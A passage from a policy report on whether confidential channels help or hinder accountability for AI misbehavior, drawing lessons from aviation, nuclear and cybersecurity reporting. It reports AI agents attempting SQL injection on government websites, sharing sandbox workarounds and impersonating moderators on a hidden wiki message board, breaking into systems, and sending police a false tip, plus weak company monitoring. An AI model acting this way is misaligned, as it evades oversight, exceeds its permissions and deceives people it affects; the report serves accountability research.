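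The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, but it can still act if it learns of a violation some other way. The pilot can then produce the receipt. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
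- The person sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

The safe harbor is narrow and does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, so a pilot cannot hide a crash by reporting it in confidence. The board is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers a report, and publishes its findings. NASA sends reports of crimes, also with names, to the Justice Department and the FAA.

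The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA publishes lessons from the reports, maintains a public database, and sends alerts to whoever can deal with a particular hazard. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) put the expected number of alerts that year at about 243, or roughly one for every 400 reports.

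NASA may have too few staff to learn all it could from so many reports. In an older account by InvestigateWest, the system's director said that about 10 part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, summarizing it and adding it to the public database. The program's funding had been flat since 1997.

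Voluntary disclosure can also come too late. Under a separate FAA program, airlines can avoid penalties by reporting their own violations before the agency finds out. Southwest Airlines tried to use the program after failing to comply with mandatory safety orders for its Boeing 737s. But whistleblowers inside the FAA had already raised the problem, so the airline did not qualify, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*. Accepting the late report would have rewarded the airline for waiting until someone else spoke up.

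### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. The utilities fund and oversee INPO, but they gave it authority to press individual members for changes, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

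INPO monitors data from nuclear plants and sends teams to inspect them, so it does not have to wait for operators to volunteer their problems. When it finds a large enough gap in performance, it records an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO's online platform lets operators compare their plants with the rest of the industry. The chair of the NRC told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

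#### Who sees the evaluations

The fullest public account of INPO's secrecy is *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. It found that INPO gave its evaluations to member utilities and to an insurer the utilities sponsored, but the public could not see them. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant had to read that plant's evaluation but could not keep a copy or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

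INPO argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid and operators more defensive. It also feared that operators would aim only to meet the legal minimum to avoid criticism. These concerns are plausible, though INPO's members had an obvious interest in keeping bad evaluations private.

INPO's opinion of a plant was secret, but some events at the plant were not. Operators separately had to tell the NRC about events such as shutdowns and departures from the plant's technical specifications, and the NRC made those reports public.

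#### Pressure to improve

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine an operator or close a plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to private but highly critical reviews and to the involvement of top executives from every US nuclear station. The chairman of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear plant, called the chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO".

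These executives have a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must help pay for a serious accident at any plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. The commentator Devanney says this made the operators one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage. Camacho reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If these pressures fail, the NRC can fine the operator or suspend its license.

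US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90 percent of the time in the three years before the Claims Journal article. In a 1998 study, MIT researchers linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. However, a plant can run reliably and still have a serious hidden fault. Federal oversight also became stricter after the accident, so INPO should not get all the credit for the improvement.

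#### What the reviews missed

In 1982 the NRC cut back its special team inspections, from 10 the previous year to between three and six a year, because INPO was carrying out similar reviews. One of the remaining teams inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984, but did not detect the potential for equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor. According to GAO, the NRC's inspection program had concentrated on how managers ran the plant. The NRC then switched to inspections that also examined the equipment.

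The NRC had pointed out a design problem at Davis-Besse in 1979 and recommended adding another pump, but it gave the operator time to study alternatives, and the feedwater system failed before the pump was installed. In 2002, workers at the same plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught it.

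INPO's private warnings also reduced what the public learned. Over about two years, the NRC decided roughly 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice that faulty settings on a type of relief valve could disable a safety system, but dropped it when INPO sent out its own report. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The public could likewise miss warnings about AI if CAISI saw no need to publish what developers had already told each other.

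### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn one another or the government about attacks. A company can share "indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a new attack technique, and ways to defend against attacks (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). It must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

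In return, the company is protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing the information, which is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. The act also restricts how regulators can use the information, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) notes. It does not protect the company from liability for the weakness that let an attacker in.

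The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the government's main exchange under the act, Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant's software sends an indicator to a government server, which distributes it to the other participants within moments. They can then block a website identified by the indicator or search their networks for signs of the same attacker, but the act doesn't require them to. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring some companies to report cyberattacks, because officials wanted a more complete picture than voluntary reports had given them.

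#### Lapses and short renewals

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that autumn, let it lapse again on January 30, 2026, and renewed it four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap funding bill later extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

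In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for 10 years. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House included a 10-year renewal in its version of the annual defense bill but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants limits on the cybersecurity agency in exchange, because he believes its past work on disinformation threatened free speech. Companies therefore can't be sure that a warning they plan to send next year will be protected.

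#### A shrinking exchange

Legal protection has not been enough to keep participants in the federal exchange. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
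| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in volume in 2024 is misleading because one cybersecurity company, which joined that March, contributed more than eight million of the year's items. The collapse in 2022 was also due to a single participant, a federal agency that had been supplying about nine million items. It left because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on poor efforts to recruit and keep them.

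The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that many of the warnings lacked the context recipients needed to tell whether a warning was still relevant. A Treasury security team received some warnings weeks or months after the attackers had become active. Some companies still believed that sharing could bring regulatory or antitrust trouble, although the act had protected them against both for years.

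*Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, is more favorable, concluding that the act had improved sharing and led to new tools. Companies can also exchange warnings outside the federal system and still have the act's protection, so the number of participants in the federal system understates the act's effect. The private companies that the DHS inspector general interviewed found the exchange useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave any feedback.

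The act does not specifically address AI. An agent's break-in at another company might count as a cybersecurity threat, so a developer could probably share the technical details under the act. The false tip to Philadelphia police would be much harder to classify that way, because it did not threaten the security of a computer system.

### Whether the same conditions exist in AI

Confidential reporting worked best in aviation and nuclear power, where only some events were kept confidential. The law required the most serious events to be disclosed publicly, so confidential reports could add detail about smaller problems without hiding the large ones. The people who received the reports also knew how to use them, and a regulator could order repairs.

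AI developers face only weak requirements to report incidents. The Hugging Face breach was far more serious than a pilot flying at the wrong altitude, yet California's officials did not consider it reportable. If developers had a protected channel for voluntary reports today, they could use it even for an event that serious.

#### Few companies and recognizable findings

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are thousands of other pilots, but the Frontier Model Forum had only six member companies in June 2026. If one of them anonymously reported that an unreleased research model had escaped from a hacking test, the other five could probably guess which company it was, especially if they recognized the tools or the style of the model's reasoning. Removing those clues would also make the problem harder to reproduce.

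A system like NASA's would suit individual employees better. An engineer who saw a troubling transcript could report it to a neutral receiver, which would remove the engineer's name even if it could not disguise the company. This would protect the engineer only if enough colleagues had seen the same transcript. Otherwise, the company could work out who had reported it.

INPO shows that a small group does not need anonymity. Its members know whose plant did badly, and their executives can press one another to improve. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly had local monopolies, so an operator had little to gain from a distant plant's bad evaluation, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. There is also no law that makes one developer pay for damage that another's agents cause. AI developers do share some political risk, since the White House responded to Anthropic's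 October disclosure with demands on every AI company.

Nuclear plant operators can also see more easily than AI developers that safety saves them money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI developer that delays a model to correct its behavior loses revenue immediately and may never know whether the delay prevented any harm.

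#### Disputed definitions

Aviation can offer a safe harbor partly because NASA's staff can usually tell an accident from a lesser event. Nuclear operators can check an event against written technical specifications. AI companies have no equivalent. Under the US guidance, each company sets its own criteria for a control incident, so it could decide whether an event belonged in the protected channel or the compulsory one.

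Developers could reduce the problem by writing down limits before each test, such as which networks an agent may reach. They would then have to report any breach of a limit, whatever anyone thought of the model's motives. This would work less well for deception, which is harder to specify in advance.

The FAA's conditions would also need some changes. GovAI has proposed testing safe harbors for AI incidents, and the FAA's 10-day limit would be a useful starting point because it runs from when the person knew, or should have known, of the violation. Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia police would have met a limit that ran only from discovery, but under the FAA's wording a regulator could also ask whether a careful company would have found the false tip sooner. The five-year condition makes less sense for a company that runs millions of tests, since one violation in the previous five years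 would leave it with no protection and little reason to report the next incident.

#### A weak regulator

Nuclear plant operators take INPO's evaluations seriously partly because the NRC has regulatory power over the plants. CAISI has no comparable power over AI developers, and no published rule ties the Commerce Department's export controls to AI misbehavior. The European Commission's powers are closer to the NRC's, if they cover research.

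Congress has not agreed on what to change. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported on December 2 that after the hacks by AI agents, House Democrats signaled they wanted new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

Even a strong regulator can come to rely too much on an industry's private system. The NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's robust safety culture. Meanwhile, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said it was too early to commit or that they might join later. Membership is voluntary, and these newcomers have not yet had the shared experience, or the insurance bills, that persuaded the older operators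 to accept close scrutiny from their peers.

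## Whether confidentiality helps or hinders accountability

A developer is accountable for a misbehavior finding if someone outside the company learns of it, can judge how serious it is, and can penalize the company for handling it badly. The penalty might be a fine, a delayed release, lost customers, or a hostile hearing in Congress.

Confidentiality can help with disclosure, because a company may tell one official what it would never publish. Its effect on judgment is mixed, because a confidential reader may get full transcripts, which the public rarely sees, but far fewer people examine them. Consequences are usually weaker, since customers and voters can't react to findings they haven't heard about, and many of the officials who receive the findings have little power of their own.

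A case can satisfy one part of accountability and fail another. Philadelphia police learned that Claude had sent them a false tip, but they could do little to Anthropic except complain. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under an order it didn't publish, so outsiders saw the consequence but couldn't judge the reasons for it.

### The case for confidentiality

People who defend confidential channels usually argue first that confidentiality makes reports more candid. If a company expects press coverage, its lawyers will edit the report and probably cut the engineers' guesses about the cause, which may be what other engineers most need. The aviation and nuclear power industries built private channels for this reason, but they also had to disclose their worst events publicly. AI developers have no such general duty, so a private channel could keep serious cases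 from the public too.

Confidential notice can also be faster than public disclosure. A company can call an official before it understands what happened, but it needs to check a public account first. Anthropic told the police about the tip two days before it published its own report. Speed is a good reason to tell some people early, but it doesn't justify silence once the company has finished checking.

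Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a transcript of an agent escaping from a sandbox, which can serve as instructions for another escape. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this danger as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to safety. The argument is hard to dispute while the flaw is unfixed. However, attackers gain little from learning that an escape happened or how long the company took to notice it, and outsiders need those facts to judge the company.

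Anthropic's other reason is that some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Removing such details can be harmless. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and add little to public understanding. But readers know this only because METR saw the passages. Someone outside the company needs to check what it removes, because a company may also be embarrassed by information it calls a trade secret.

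### The case against confidentiality

A company that reports privately can choose its mildest or best-understood cases, and nobody else will know what it left out. Defenders of confidential sharing can fairly reply that public reports are selective too, because a developer decides what goes into its system card. A confidential reader can choose what to examine, but only if the company provides access to the logs rather than just a summary.

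Even investigators who can read real transcripts may see only a small part of the record. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, almost all their data came from July 7 to 13, according to Redwood Research. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. OpenAI has said that its agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onward, and that they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators couldn't examine either of these, but they could tell the public that they hadn't.

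Secrecy also makes delay easier, because nobody is waiting for an answer. In several of the 2026 cases, though, much of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong, and publishing rules can't shorten that period directly.

Another objection is that recipients of confidential findings often depend on the company's goodwill. A tester that can lose access has a reason to soften its criticism. But the European Commission receives incident reports in confidence and can still impose large fines. UK AISI and CAISI can't impose fines, so the objection holds for them.

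The most far-reaching objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the checkers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity but helped produce METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons:

- **Rivals learn from it.** Developers find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about one another's safety methods from publications. Cotra says a private program for sharing evidence between companies has been tried and proved very difficult.
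- **Outside scientists can take part.** They would suffer from a loss of control over AI as much as anyone, but they have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly. Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- **Readers can compare evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated thoroughly or was too friendly with the company.

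Cotra argues that publishing transcripts of AI agents at work is useful even if few people can interpret them, because the science is too young to leave to a handful of inspectors. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. If there were an agreed standard, inspectors could apply it in private, as they do at nuclear plants. Without one, a private verdict depends on a few people's judgment on questions where other experts might disagree.

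Cotra acknowledges that the argument has limits. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code, and readers still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying.

### A model of the decision to report

A simple model shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a company has already found some misbehavior and cares only about cost. Let *C* be the cost of reporting it, *p* the chance that outsiders will discover it if the company stays silent, and *D* the damage to the company if they do. The company reports when

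*C* < *p* × *D*

Suppose that publishing a finding at once would cost a company $30 million in lost sales and other trouble, and that being caught withholding it would cost $100 million. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, withholding it costs $10 million on average, so the company won't publish.

Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting to $5 million, which is less than the expected cost of silence, so the company now has a reason to tell someone. Better detection by outsiders strengthens that reason by raising the expected cost of silence. If the chance of discovery rises to 40 percent, silence costs an average of $40 million, and even immediate publication becomes cheaper.

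The two effects can work against each other. Suppose a confidential report may still leak, with the same probability that outsiders would discover an unreported finding, and that a leak would cost the company $20 million. This is less than $100 million because the company can show that it told officials. The company could also publish after it has fixed the problem, which would cost $20 million in total. Its average costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

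| Chance of discovery | Stay silent | Report in confidence | Publish after a repair | Publish at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 20 | 30 |
| 40% | 40 | 13 | 20 | 30 |

A confidential channel helps accountability when outsiders are unlikely to discover the misbehavior, because the company would otherwise have told nobody. It may harm accountability when discovery is more likely, because a company with no private option would have published its findings, and the channel lets it tell only an official.

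In the model, the company may also stop reporting if every confidential report must become public after a repair. If the chance of discovery is 40 percent, the company obeys the rule, because publishing later costs $20 million and silence costs an expected $40 million. If the chance is 10 percent, it goes back to saying nothing, and lawmakers would need to raise the damage from being caught above $200 million to make the rule work.

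The fines set by law vary widely. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, California's maximum fine of $1 million adds at most $100,000 to the average cost of hiding one incident. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual sales adds up to €60 million. Neither fine adds to that cost if the law doesn't require the company to report the incident.

The model leaves out conscience, staff who might leak, and the trust a company might earn by being open. It also leaves out the benefit of the warning to rivals. Because that benefit goes to others, companies will tend to report less than would be best for everyone. A company can also avoid deciding whether to report by not searching its logs.

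The harm a company expects from reporting also depends on what happened to the last company that reported. After Anthropic disclosed its models' actions on government websites in October, the White House task force called those actions "unauthorized and fraudulent". The next company may reasonably expect a public report to do it more harm.

### How much outsiders can detect

Outsiders can sometimes discover misbehavior without the developer's help. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reconstructed the activity of AI agents from public archives. Transluce, a research organization that studies how AI models behave, published it on September 30.

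The agents had left records by sending requests through other websites. One was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page on request and save a copy. When an agent used it to fetch a government page, the archive kept the address, including anything the agent had added to it.

On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website with data on civil rights in schools. They tried odd values, such as -1, 999 and an empty space, where the site expected a number for a state. Within 40 seconds they had moved on to SQL injection, a basic hacking technique, but the attempt failed. They had added the text "OR 1=1", a condition that is always true and can make a badly protected database return records it should have filtered out.

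The agents were probably looking for something harmless. Their searches matched a question in a public Google benchmark about which of four states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI. The data on the site was already public, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services.

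Cable and colleagues told the Education Department about the attempted hack on September 25, 100 days after it happened. They also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. Those requests sought divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but the researchers lacked the evidence to attribute the attempts to the company with confidence.

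This kind of detection raises the chance that a company will be caught, but only for some kinds of misbehavior. It was possible here only because the agents reached the internet, used a service that kept public records, and left a clue to their owner. If an agent lied to its operator or sabotaged a training run inside the company, an outsider would probably find nothing. Even when there are traces, the researchers can't see the agent's reasoning. For example, Cable and colleagues could not tell why the agents had tried some of the odd values.

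Incidents can also be hard to attribute. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a possible case of agents searching historical newspapers, but neither the model nor its operator is known. Another entry describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried, without confirmed success, to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency or get past its bot checks while running public benchmarks. Anyone can run such benchmarks, so the company that made a model may not have been operating it.

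#### The German wiki

OpenAI's wiki incident is a better test of whether detection changes what companies disclose, because the company reportedly knew about the activity before outsiders exposed it. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) worked from public information in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers used its edit history to rebuild deleted pages.

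The agents had used the wiki to share answers and ways around their sandbox restrictions. They also impersonated its moderators and noticed when the site's owner deleted their messages. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board. The researchers published on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It also acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly.

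That sequence fits the model. OpenAI kept quiet while silence seemed to carry little risk, then confirmed the incident within a day once outsiders had published the evidence. This doesn't prove that the company weighed the risks, since it may still have been investigating or may have thought the wiki too minor to announce. OpenAI's report to the European Commission is undated, so it doesn't establish whether regulators knew before the public did.

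#### What a public disclosure set off

The public Hugging Face disclosure led other developers to search their own records and find similar cases. A confidential report to one government would not have prompted those searches unless officials had passed on the warning, which no law required them to do.

Confidential sharing can also help accountability. Preparing files for an outsider can lead a company to examine them more closely, even if the public never sees them. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

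GovAI observed that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from several kinds of source, which suggests that no single channel was enough. But this can't show how well confidential reporting worked, because the public may never learn of a finding that a company reported and fixed in private. The evidence is therefore bound to include more failures of confidential reporting than successes.

### What the public versions left out

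METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report offer a rare comparison of what a company published with what it showed an outsider. Anthropic argued in the report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment was unlikely to cause much harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of dangerous behavior. Monitoring of internal use is one of those safeguards, so its quality affects how much a reader should trust the report's conclusion.

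For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

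The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the METR reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report could therefore have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate.

The case supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic gave METR material that made the company look worse, which it might not have shared if everything had to be public. It also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. But the public learned only that the monitoring was weaker, and did not see the examples that would show how much weaker. The reviewers had also seen only the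 internal report, which Anthropic had written, and did not search the company's logs.

A second review shows how a small difference in wording can matter. It concerned AI speeding up research, which isn't misbehavior, but the problem with redaction is the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the text that METR read, the central estimate was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

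The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

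That right is valuable because the public can't tell a harmless cut from an important one without hearing from someone who has read both versions. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw little public value in the missing passages, but in the October review, the withheld examples changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. This is meant to narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders can check. The evaluators see confidential material and publish what their agreements allow.

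Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms improve on the ones METR had accepted earlier for its October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It also says it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

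A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which would investigate an agreed subject. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangements also include procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success. It is encouraging that the company chose an organization that had just published unflattering evidence about OpenAI's agents. But Transluce now has access it could lose, so readers should watch whether it continues its outside investigations of OpenAI.

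OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was walking back Altman's September 12 pledge. He found it plausible that the program met OpenAI's looser commitment under the White House accord.

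#### The dispute over Apollo's access

The dispute that followed shows the weakness of the arrangement and one protection against it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a team of six that would work inside OpenAI for four months. The team would study whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

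By December 4, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, the group behind the wiki investigation, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

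Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. But they know about the dispute, and Apollo Research had insisted in advance on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". If the agreement's scope had been secret, a vague report in the spring might have looked like a clean result.

However, the right to describe the limits doesn't give an assessor the missing data. Apollo can embarrass OpenAI or leave, but it can't compel the company to show it another model. Embedded assessors can greatly improve judgments, but only regulators, customers or the company can impose consequences.

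### Deadlines, delayed publication and combined reports

OpenAI responded to the wiki incident by saying in September that it was "past time" to define how developers should share cases of misaligned behavior, and that it would publish a framework within weeks. A company's own disclosure framework can reduce delay if it includes deadlines, because outsiders can then point to a missed date. It also helps with cases that the law doesn't clearly cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories for security breaches and serious harm.

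The effect of a disclosure deadline depends largely on when it starts running. A company could delay disclosure by investigating slowly if the deadline ran from the end of its investigation. If the deadline instead ran from the date an employee or monitoring system first flagged the event, and the company had to publish that date, outsiders could count how long disclosure took. The framework would still depend on the company's own definition of misalignment, and a company can revise its own rules.

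Delayed publication is a better answer when details are dangerous. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw and publish once it has had time to issue a fix. AI misbehavior is harder to handle this way because it may be unclear when a developer has fixed a tendency to deceive. Setting a publication date in advance would prevent the delay from becoming permanent. The developer could ask for an extension, but someone else should decide whether to grant it, and the public should at least learn that a finding is being withheld.

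Combined reports hide which company supplied a finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies could request redactions and anonymity or withdraw without publicity, but the report did not need their approval. These terms probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. METR says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability. A reader might learn that monitoring is weak in the industry without knowing which company needs to improve it, and would not know if the company with the worst record had dropped out.

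The middle courses help with different parts of accountability:

| Arrangement | Who learns of a finding | Who can judge it | What consequence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework with deadlines | The public, for events the company counts | Anyone, but mainly from the company's account | Criticism if the company misses a deadline |
| Embedded assessors | The assessors first, then the public in part | The assessors, within the agreed scope | A critical report or a public withdrawal |
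| Publication after a set delay | Officials first, then everyone | Officials, then outside scientists | Regulatory action, followed by public pressure |
| Combined reports | The public, without company names | Anyone, for industry trends | Pressure on the industry as a whole |

Some of these could work together. A company might give an official and an embedded assessor the full transcript within days, publish the fact of the incident soon afterward, and release the technical details on a fixed date. Combined figures could cover near-misses too numerous to describe individually. The assessor would need the right to tell the public if the company missed a step, and the official would need the power to act.
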